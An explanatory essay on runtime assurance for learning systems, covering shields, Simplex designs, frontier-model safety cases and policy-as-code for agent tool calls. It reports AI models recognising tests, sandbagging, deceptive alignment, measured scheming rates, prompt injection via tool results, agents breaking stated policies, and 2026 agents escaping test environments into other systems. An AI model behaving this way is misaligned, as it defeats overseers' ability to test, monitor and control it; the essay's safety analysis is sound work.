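In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. On a real machine, its errors can cause damage long before training ends. A *shield* is a monitor that stops unsafe actions from reaching the machine during training, and afterwards if engineers leave it in place. According to Phan and colleagues, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for computing the shield automatically from a formal safety rule and knowledge of how the system behaves.

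In a small invented example of the calculation, a robot moves along a corridor toward a wall. At each step it raises its speed by one, lowers it by one or keeps it the same, then moves as many cells as its new speed. The program first marks every crash as a lost state. It then marks as lost any state from which every available action leads to a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more. At speed 2 with no free cells ahead, the robot is lost, because it hits the wall even if it slows to 1. At speed 3 it needs at least three free cells, because it moves two cells when it slows to speed 2 and one more when it slows to speed 1, before it can stop.

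Suppose the robot is moving at speed 2 with three free cells ahead. Speeding up would leave it at speed 3 with no free cells, which is a lost state, so the shield blocks that action. Keeping its speed and slowing down are both safe, and the shield lets the learner choose between them. If other robots share the corridor, an action counts as safe only if it is safe against every move they could make.

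Engineers do not have to design a safe controller by hand, and the learner keeps as much freedom as the rule allows. But the calculation needs a finite list of states and actions, so engineers must first build a suitable finite abstraction of any machine with continuous positions and speeds. A robot with 32 distance sensors has $10^{32}$ combinations of readings even if engineers round each reading to ten levels.

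Shielding during training can also produce a controller that is unsafe without its shield. Phan and colleagues tested this on an inverted pendulum with two learning algorithms, training each for a million time steps. In one version, they replaced each unrecoverable action with the safe controller's action and trained the learner on the replacement. In the other, they kept the rejected action as a training example with a large penalty, and used safe actions only to end the trial. They ran the trained controllers without the shield from 1,000 starting positions. With both algorithms, the controllers trained on replacements produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, while those trained with penalties never did. Using random safe actions as the replacements did not help.

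The pendulum is a small problem, but the explanation is likely to apply to others. A learner trained only on corrected actions gets no signal that the actions it proposed were bad. A clean record with the shield on is therefore evidence about the shield rather than the controller, and engineers who remove the shield after training may find that the controller never learned to avoid danger.

### Neural Simplex: retraining in service

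The original Simplex leaves the safe controller in control after an override until somebody turns the advanced controller back on. This makes sense if the advanced controller has a bug, but leaving it off usually ends the mission. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex retrains the advanced controller, a neural network, while the safe controller is running, and returns control to it automatically.

1. At each time step, the decision module predicts where the network's command would take the machine. If the result is outside the recoverable region, the safe controller takes over.
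2. The network keeps proposing commands, which the machine does not execute. A simulator works out what each would have done.
3. A learning algorithm updates the network from these simulated results, with a large penalty for any command that would have triggered an override.
4. The decision module returns control once the machine is well inside the recoverable region, or once a simulation shows that the updated network would not trigger another override soon.

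In one experiment, a rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its top speed was 0.8 m/s and it could brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needed at most 0.2 m to stop. The switching rule added 0.2 m of clearance and another 0.01 m for obstacles jutting into the gaps between sensors. At top speed, the safe controller took over if the next step would bring the nearest sensor reading below 0.41 m, and the network regained control only when the reading reached 0.81 m. The higher threshold for returning control prevents rapid switching between the two controllers. Setting that threshold badly would waste time but could not endanger the rover, because the override check continues at every step.

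The researchers ran the rover from 10,000 random starting positions. The safe controller took over in 456 runs and was in charge for about 71,000 time steps, each of which produced one update to the network. They then tested four versions of the network by itself, from the same 1,000 starting positions:

| Updates in service | Would have triggered an override | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
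|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Three million more steps of the original training helped less than these 71,000 updates. In service, the network learned from the places where the rover got into trouble. But the obstacles stayed in the same positions throughout training and testing, so the table gives little evidence of how the retrained network would do in a new field.

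The safety guarantee held throughout the retraining, although the system changed its own controller tens of thousands of times without anyone reviewing the changes. The guarantee did not cover the arrival rate. After 20,000 updates, the network triggered fewer overrides but ran out of time more often, so anyone relying on it to arrive on time would have had to test that version separately. A safety monitor would not have caught the slow runs, because a rover can run out of time without breaking a safety rule.

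The second experiment used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its strongest fallback is to switch off the pump, and it cannot remove insulin already delivered. The recoverable region therefore includes only states from which blood sugar will stay out of the severe range after the pump stops. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. It triggered overrides in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When tested alone from 1,000 starting points, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did. Fallbacks for digital work have a similar difficulty with irreversible actions.

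### Doing without a verified fallback

A safe controller is often hard to build, and for a machine with complicated dynamics there may be no direct way to design one and prove it correct. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that does not require the backup controller to be proven correct, so the backup can also be a neural network and can make mistakes.

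The system starts with a stored plan, a sequence of commands shown to be safe indefinitely, such as steering to the side of the road and stopping. At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command, and the backup controller builds an escape plan that starts with that command. The decision module checks the whole plan against a model of the machine. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one and the machine executes its first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the machine follows the stored plan. Because the first stored plan is safe and only another safe plan can replace it, the machine always has a safe plan to follow.

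In simulations, groups of F-16s controlled directly by neural networks collided when they tried to cross the same circle. With the decision module in place, 15 aircraft crossed the circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart. They flew in a pattern that nobody had programmed and that resembled a roundabout.

For a system that changes itself, this design leaves fewer components to protect. The safety proof would still hold if both controllers rewrote themselves, provided they could not alter the decision module, the stored plan or the model of the machine. The design also requires more computation while the machine is running, and checking a plan for a large and uncertain system may take longer than the interval between commands.

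### A taxiing aircraft and a standard for it

Aviation engineers have turned the same idea into a standard. In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM published F3269-17, which describes how to bound the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions", a term that covers learned components. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aim much like that of Simplex. If the US Federal Aviation Administration accepted the monitors and the architecture, a manufacturer could keep developing the complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle. This was a goal of the standard's development, and regulators had not necessarily agreed to it.

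Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, with academic and industrial partners, built a demonstration based on the standard, using Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The aircraft steers by a camera-based neural network, like those He and Schumann tested, that estimates its distance from the centre line. Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional methods. The first adds up GPS velocities, the second looks for the line with ordinary image processing, and the third adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors. A selector uses the estimate with the highest confidence, which is usually the one from GPS. It switches to image processing when GPS is missing or less accurate, and to the inertial estimate when neither is available.

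A contingency manager uses the chosen estimate to predict where the aircraft would be if it stopped, and orders normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitor's uncertainty to shrink, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on the runway. The engineers generated the code for the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that the code meets them.

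The team deliberately trained the network badly to produce failures. One version was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at four in the afternoon, when the light was different. Another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. In both cases the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The demonstration shows that the parts work together on chosen failures, but not how often they would fail in service, because Cofer's presentation doesn't give the number of runs or the rate of missed or needless interventions.

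Cofer also asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. In this case they can, partly because the monitor only has to detect whether the aircraft is about to leave the pavement, while good steering requires a precise position. The monitor can also use a map of the runway. A monitor for "do not give bad medical advice" would have no comparable way to simplify its task.

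### Evidence from fighter aircraft

Runtime assurance has moved furthest from demonstration into service in fighter aircraft. The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision system rescued an unconscious student pilot over Arizona less than two years after the service installed it on the F-16. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a cockpit warning sounded and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student three times to recover. The system took over at about the third call.

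This is good evidence that the mechanism can work in a real in-flight emergency, but one incident is not enough to estimate its success rate. That would require the number of flight hours, of dives in which the system should have acted but didn't, and of recoveries the pilot didn't need. A dramatic rescue is also more likely to become public than an unnecessary pull-up.

The controller on that flight was also a trained human who seldom needs rescuing, whereas the rover's network initially needed an override in one run out of ten. If a monitor fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, a controller that needs it once in 10,000 hours will cause an accident about every 10 million hours, but a controller that needs it ten times an hour will cause one every 100 hours. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present runtime assurance as adding confidence, not as a substitute for having some confidence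 in the controller.

### Wrong readings, wrong models and needless switching

In the braking example, small errors can break the guarantee even when the monitor applies its rule correctly. Suppose the distance sensor reads 17.35 m, which is 1 m too high. The monitor lets the vehicle accelerate for one more period, leaving only 11.1 m when braking starts, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s. If the sensor is right but the road is wet, and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² the model assumes, the vehicle hits at about 4.9 m/s, or nearly 18 km/h.

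Separate sensors help with the first problem, which is why the taxiing aircraft did not rely on the camera alone. If the monitor uses the same camera as the controller, one dirty lens can mislead both. The second problem can appear during operation even if the model was right at the start. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the machine moves, so the original Simplex design may no longer work. They propose a modified architecture to handle software and physical failures together.

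The usual defence is to make pessimistic assumptions. Assuming 1 m of sensor error and wet-road braking raises the switching distance from 17.35 m to about 21.4 m. On a dry road with a good sensor, the safe controller will then often take over unnecessarily. If the assumptions are pessimistic enough, the advanced controller hardly ever drives. Mehmood and colleagues observe that a decision module that rejects every new plan satisfies their safety theorem. They therefore prove a second theorem, giving conditions under which the advanced controller keeps full control, but it applies only with an ideal backup controller and an ideal decision module. In real systems, engineers have to find the balance by testing.

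Monitors on modern robots face a harder version of the wrong-reading problem, because they often work from a description of the scene that another learned model has produced. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an October 2026 research agenda by Zheng, Ruchkin and 12 colleagues, gives the example of a pedestrian missing from that description. All the later reasoning can then be formally correct but based on a wrong description of the scene. The paper says that complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach. It proposes Simplex as the operating layer for robots and vehicles that use large pretrained models. The models could propose actions, but a shield would reject or modify any action that would break a rule, and a verified safe controller would take over if the assumptions behind the learned controller failed altogether.

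The agenda is a proposal and reports no experiments. It distinguishes proof from test evidence. Engineers can prove that a monitor implements its rule, but they often need testing to set the rule's numbers, such as how uncertain a perception model may be before the safe controller takes over. Zheng and colleagues insist that this testing provides evidence for a threshold, not a guarantee. The threshold can also become outdated while the proof stays valid, for instance when the vehicle moves to a city with different weather.

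Updates to the perception model therefore need more care than updates to the controller in a 1990s Simplex system. If a new version still meets the specification for its outputs, engineers may need to recheck only that component. If the new version changes what the scene description means, several claims that depend on the description may fail at once. Zheng and colleagues treat the rules for deciding which evidence remains valid after an update as an unsolved research problem.

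## Safety cases for frontier models

Unlike the designers of a taxiing aircraft, developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, do not know what their system will be used for and cannot list the states it must avoid. Researchers nevertheless began writing safety cases for these models in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues published a general method in March, and Buhl and colleagues a guide in October. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme, and two leading developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, included them in their policies.

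### A system without a fixed use

Hawkins could define the routine use of an insulin pump by citing its user's guide. But in Buhl and colleagues' example, anyone with a free online account can use the model for almost anything. Because nobody knows the tasks in advance, the safety case can describe the setting only by stating who has access and which safeguards are running.

When a model's tasks aren't known in advance, nobody can be sure of having listed every hazard. Papers on frontier safety cases mostly deal with this by limiting the claim to catastrophes, which they define differently. Clymer and colleagues count thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage as a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues give tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. Under either definition, a developer's safety case would not help the clinic with dosing errors,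 because they harm one patient at a time.

Unlike an insulin pump, a frontier model can also pick up signs that a situation is artificial, and it may behave differently when people test it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this *evaluation awareness* may be more common than the company believes. The bound from a clean test record holds only if the model behaves the same in tests as in real use. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help if the model recognises those too.

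### Cannot, could not get away with it, would not

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model will not contribute to a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. In an *inability argument*, the developer claims that the model lacks the skill to contribute, even if a user or the model itself tries. In a *safeguards argument*, the developer accepts that the model may have the skill but claims that measures such as filtering requests and monitoring accounts would prevent the harm. Some safeguards arguments rely on containment, which limits what the model can reach or change. In a *behavioural argument*, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but would not, because its training has left it with no tendency to.

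The behavioural argument is the hardest to support with tests, since a model that behaved well only under observation would pass the same tests. It also provides little assurance against users who trick the model into helping with a task whose purpose the model doesn't recognise.

Buhl and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability arguments for 2024's systems, and to need the other arguments as dangerous capabilities grew. That time seems to have come for cyberattacks, because a developer can't base a safety case on inability if it can't rule out the capability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had preliminary evidence in August that its upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy.

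### An inability argument from claim to evidence

Buhl and colleagues illustrate the inability argument with an imaginary trillion-parameter model. The objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. Testers could never show this by counting safe conversations. If people held a billion equally risky conversations with the model each year, fewer than one in $10^{16}$ could end in catastrophe, and demonstrating that would take about $3 \times 10^{16}$ test conversations without a catastrophe. An inability argument doesn't depend on this count, because a model that lacks a skill needed to cause the catastrophe lacks it in every conversation.

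With cyberattacks as the example, the argument goes like this:

1. The developer claims that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tries.
2. The developer identifies the routes to catastrophe, one of which might be helping an unskilled attacker to disable a power grid. The evidence is a report on how the developer searched for routes, with outside verification.
3. For each route, the developer sets a *red line*, a level of skill below which the model could not bring about the harm. The evidence is a record of which experts the developer consulted and what they concluded.
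4. The developer shows that the model is below every red line. The evidence is a set of test results, the code that produced them, and a report from outside testers who tried to get more out of the model.
5. The developer argues that the model will stay below the red lines for a stated period. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some further training. The evidence is a forecast from past trends. Once improvements exceed the allowance, the developer must write a new case.

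A gap at any step defeats the conclusion. The developer may have missed a route, or the experts may have set a red line too high. At the fourth step, a poor score may mean that the testers used the model badly or that the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*. An inability argument therefore needs some evidence about how the model behaves under test, so it is not fully independent of the behavioural argument.

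The fifth step matters most for an agent that changes itself. Each tool the clinic agent writes may let it do something the developer's testers never saw. The developer's allowance might cover this, but somebody would have to check. The developer doesn't see the clinic's tools, and the clinic probably doesn't know how large that allowance is.

### What safety engineers find missing

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York accept that frontier models need safety cases but think the frontier AI literature has left out much of the method. Writers on frontier AI justify safety cases by citing their use in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The York researchers argue that this justification doesn't apply unless those writers also adopt the techniques used in those fields.

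Their main complaint is that safety cases for frontier models usually start too late. Engineers consider an aircraft safe to fly because of decisions they made throughout its development, not only because of flight tests. Frontier cases mostly start from a finished model and depend on whether tests reveal anything bad. By then the developer has already made choices that affect safety, such as whether to filter weapons information out of the training data or whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people cannot read.

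Feakins and colleagues also find no consistent account of what counts as a hazard. They ask whether a model's pursuit of a badly specified goal is a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. In established practice, a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or pay for further work.

Some of the faults are in the arguments. In a 2024 template for cyber risk by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The York authors reply that Haddon-Cave, who recommended risk cases after the Nimrod inquiry, meant them to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence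 considered and rejected them. Using both could still help with AI, where reviewers have less experience to draw on.

Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on extreme risks. They note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They turn to the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable, which lets an operator stop when the cost of reducing a risk further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the severity is infinite, the benefit of any further reduction is also infinite, so no cost would be disproportionate.

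Their own example is a GSN tree whose top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The tree addresses two hazardous events under that goal: the model's capability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims during training while pursuing others. For each event, they argue separately over controls during development, at deployment and after release, and support each resulting goal with evidence.

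A short risk assessment in the same paper illustrates the reasoning that would support the weapons branch. The training data are too large for the developer to remove all the relevant knowledge. Training on human preferences makes the model refuse many harmful requests but not all, so the developer adds *deliberative alignment*, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users more. For deceptive behaviour, the paper cites work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, in which deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. These rates were measured in tests, so a model that had learned to recognise the tests could produce a similar drop.

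The tree has a place in its argument for evidence from every stage, which many safety case sketches for frontier models lack, but it cannot make up for missing evidence. It draws on published studies of different models, so it is a pattern for a safety case rather than a case for any actual system. It covers only two of many hazards.

### Partial cases and their effect on companies

Researchers who write safety cases for frontier models don't claim that their cases are complete. Buhl and colleagues say their sketch might not be sound even for near-term systems. Researchers have not agreed on what an adequate case must contain, and more capable models will need safety techniques that don't exist yet. Working out one branch of a case can reveal which evidence is missing before the rest is written. Buhl and colleagues also say that a case could inform the decision to start a training run, so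 the two groups differ on timing more in emphasis than in principle.

It is less clear that a safety case would change what a company does. Joshua Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking, because writing a case makes researchers consider failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, expects it to make their thinking less clear. Like Leveson, he objects to having people argue that a system is safe. He would rather companies report the risks they find, and he doubts that a company would voluntarily slow down because it couldn't write a convincing case. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies to the version used for frontier models.

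Their answer addresses the quality of the thinking but not the doubt about incentives, to which Anthropic's recent history gives some support. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* records that the company's earlier policy promised an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. The policy that replaced it in February 2026 relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic plans to publish every three to six months. The reports are supposed to be candid about the overall risk, even where Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. The new policy also drops the commitment to slow down or stop if the company cannot give enough assurance. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not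 a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

### Anthropic's published argument

The Risk Report of August 2026 is nonetheless a published argument about actual models, including one called Mythos 5. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims and uses all three kinds of argument. The first claim, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", concerns inability. The third, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed, concerns behaviour. The fifth and sixth address whether safeguards would limit the harm.

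Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if misalignment is both pervasive and unknown, so its argument relies heavily on the third claim. The company supports that claim with experience of its earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. It says that each of these alone indicates that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and they are meant to show together that it is very unlikely.

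This is reasonable if the four lines of evidence fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each would miss a misaligned model one time in three. All four would then miss it one time in 81. But if there were also a one-in-ten chance that the model recognised its tests, and that this made all four lines fail, the chance of a miss would be about 11%. Evidence about the training process helps here because it depends less on how the model behaves under test.

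Outside checks on the argument are still limited. The report contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is hardly independent. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, questioned the method of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

Alongside the reports, Anthropic publishes safety goals with target dates. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one as completed in October 2026, almost three months early. The company had promised to develop an internal method that would match its outside bug hunters' combined efforts to find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters. It built an automated system and compared its results with those of bug bounties it had run on its biological filters from April to September. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

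### OpenAI's guidelines after the summer's incidents

Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that during the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and in some cases broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were still being tested, so a safety case written for a release decision would have come too late.

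In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Critics in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) had argued in July that the models already met the company's own "Critical" standard. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether it agreed, but it promised a technical report.

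*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

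Under the guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and track how often models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that can block a run. The guidelines also call for secure test environments and live monitoring, with an automatic pause if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

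Several of the rules should reduce confirmation bias. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team looks for weaknesses in the case and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI follows a prepared plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI said in September that it was still putting these rules into practice.

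The guidelines make safety cases part of development, as the York authors wanted, although OpenAI links its stricter requirements to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, extends safety reviews to later stages, so a model must now pass one before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. In the post, OpenAI also says it has introduced safety cases. Neither the guidelines nor the post is a safety case for a named model, so readers have no claims about a specific model to examine, as they do in Anthropic's report.

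David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, doubts that new rules will be enough. He resigned and argued in October that the problem was the company's culture, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. In the research literature, Feakins and colleagues criticise Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute for implying that arguments from organisational culture matter only for low-capability systems, when a careful organisation probably matters more for systems that are more capable and less transparent.

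A few outsiders will see some of OpenAI's evidence. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, and thezvi describes these agreements in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One assessor, Transluce, will receive safety-case documentation during a six-week engagement but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months testing four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

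None of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom the company had recently dismissed say the access falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

Common standards could make such cases easier to judge, because each developer now decides what its own case must show. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI wants every developer to prove that its safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model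 is doing. OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify the perplexity figures it has published. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

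## Policy-as-code for agents' tool calls

Policy-as-code determines whether an agent may make a particular tool call, such as whether a clinic's agent may send a given medication order. A safety case for a frontier model does not specify this. The method began in cloud computing, where software constantly has to check whether a particular user or program may read a file or start a server.

### From cloud servers to agents

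Open Policy Agent makes such decisions using rules written in the Rego language. Cedar, a later language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is more restricted. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Cedar has no loops and keeps no state between decisions, so every evaluation finishes and a program can analyse the rules mathematically.

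Both engines evaluate a single request at a time. In announcing its Agent Control Specification, Microsoft points out that neither models an agent's loop. They don't specify when to check the rules, which facts to collect first or how to enforce the decision. In Microsoft's example, an agent has a credential that lets it post to Slack, a workplace chat service. Posting a meeting summary is harmless, but the same call becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

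Researchers began to supply the missing parts in 2025 with rule languages such as *AgentSpec* (2025) and *Progent* (2025). In March 2026, AWS released a commercial service, AgentCore Policy, in 13 regions (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Microsoft has published two open-source projects for the same purpose.

### One call from proposal to log

Suppose the clinic's agent proposes a 30-day supply of a blood-pressure drug. A typical system handles the call in five steps:

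1. *Interception.* The model produces a tool call. The harness, or a gateway between the agent and its tools, holds the call before anything happens.
2. *Typed request.* The harness turns the call into a record whose fields have declared types, so the supply is the number 30 and not a phrase. It adds other facts that the rules need, such as whose login the agent is using and whether an allergy check is on file.
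3. *Evaluation.* The engine compares the record with the rules.
4. *Verdict.* The harness carries out the engine's decision. After a refusal, the agent usually receives an error message and can try something else.
5. *Log.* The system records the request and the verdict so that staff can audit them later.

Microsoft's specification allows checks at eight points in an agent's run, including before the model reads a user's message, after a tool returns its result and before the agent sends its final answer. The check on tool results matters because an attacker can plant instructions in a document or web page.

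For the clinic, two rules in the style of Cedar might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is Clinic::Agent,
  action == Action::"write_medication_order",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.getTag("acting_for") == "doctor" &&
  context.session.allergy_check_on_file == true &&
  context.input.days_supply <= 30
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"write_medication_order",
  resource
)
when { context.input.drug_class == "opioid" };
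```

The first rule permits an order if the agent is acting for a doctor, an allergy check is on file and the supply is for 30 days or less. The second forbids any opioid order.

Cedar refuses a request by default and allows it only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. If the allergy check is missing, the first rule does not match, so the engine refuses the order even though no rule forbids it. An opioid order from a doctor matches both rules, and the engine refuses it because a forbid rule overrides a permit rule. The engine also refuses a call to any tool that no rule covers. Most omissions by the rule-writer therefore block legitimate requests rather than create security holes, and staff are more likely to notice a blocked request.

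Some facts in these rules are more trustworthy than others. AWS notes that a fact about the user can come from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, whereas the model fills in the arguments of the tool call. This is not a problem for the length of supply, because the engine checks the same number that the pharmacy receives. But if the model gives an opioid's drug class as "analgesic", the second rule doesn't match and the order may go through. The harness should therefore look up the class from the drug's code instead of accepting the model's label.

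### Why a rule in the prompt is only advice

The clinic could also instruct the agent in its prompt never to order medication without an allergy check, but compliance would then depend on the model itself. As Microsoft points out, the model receives such instructions in the same stream as users' messages, retrieved documents and text that an attacker may have written.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested agents with the full policy in their prompts. When nothing else enforced the policy, agents in 20% to 78% of runs broke rules that a program could have enforced. The rate depended on the model, the tools and whether the simulated user was trying to manipulate the agent. On an airline benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 cut the rate from 52% to 20%. Current models would probably do better still, but a lower rate doesn't guarantee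 that an agent will follow the policy on a given run.

### What Cedar's analysis can catch

Because Cedar is restricted, AWS can translate Cedar rules into mathematical formulas and check them for mistakes before anyone uses them. In one AWS example, a refund rule can never match because it requires the customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier. In another, a discount rule always matches because it covers orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100.

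The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, the old version allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition that limits this exception to orders above 200 units. The new version therefore allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old one refused, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter. The analysis identifies the new version as more permissive.

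The analysis cannot check whether a rule matches what its writer intended. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds must be "$500 or less", but the rule tests for less than 500. The engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500, and the same mistake in a dose limit could be more serious. The analysis would not report an error because the rule is consistent.

Trying the rules on real work can reveal some of these mismatches. AgentCore Policy has a log-only mode, which AWS suggests using to validate a policy before enforcing it. The clinic could run its rules in this mode for a week and count the legitimate orders the rules would have refused.

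AgentCore Policy checks only the calls that pass through its gateway, so the clinic would need network controls to stop the agent's scripts from reaching the pharmacy by another route.

### How the designs differ

Each rule in AgentSpec has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to make a payment and the amount exceeds a threshold, the user must confirm the payment. Progent's rules allow or forbid tools and their arguments, and can include a fallback for a blocked call. A language model can write these rules for each user request and revise them as the agent works. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead to looser rules.

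In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) add a mathematical proof about the rule's code. The designs also differ in how much they leave to a language model or a trained classifier:

| Design | Form of the rules | Response to a violation | What a model or classifier may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSpec* | Trigger, condition and response | For example, user confirmation or self-examination by the agent | Examine the agent's own action |
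| *Progent* | Allow and forbid rules on tools and arguments | Refusal or a chosen fallback | Write and revise the rules |
| *VeriGuard* | A Python function with a proof | From ending the task to asking the agent for a new plan | Write the function and its specification, and supply its arguments |
| Microsoft's Agent Control Specification | Rules for an existing engine, such as Rego | Warning, refusal or escalation | Supply evidence to the rules |
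| AWS's AgentCore Policy | Cedar | Refusal | Draft rules from plain English and supply risk scores |

### What VeriGuard proves

VeriGuard starts with a safety request in plain English. A language model writes a policy function in Python, together with constraints that describe what must be true before and after the function runs. The system resolves ambiguities, with the user's help if available, and tests the function on sample cases. A program verifier then tries to prove the statement

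$$\{C_{\rm pre}\}\; p\; \{C_{\rm post}\},$$

which means that if the conditions $C_{\rm pre}$ hold when the function $p$ starts, the conditions $C_{\rm post}$ hold when it ends. If the proof fails, the verifier returns an error or a counterexample, and the model revises its work.

The proof shows only that the code satisfies the constraints. Miculicich and colleagues say that the user must check by hand whether the constraints express what they wanted. A language model also reads the agent's activity at run time and fills in the function's arguments. If the model misreads a dose of 50 mg as 5 mg, the function will approve the wrong number even though its code satisfies the constraints.

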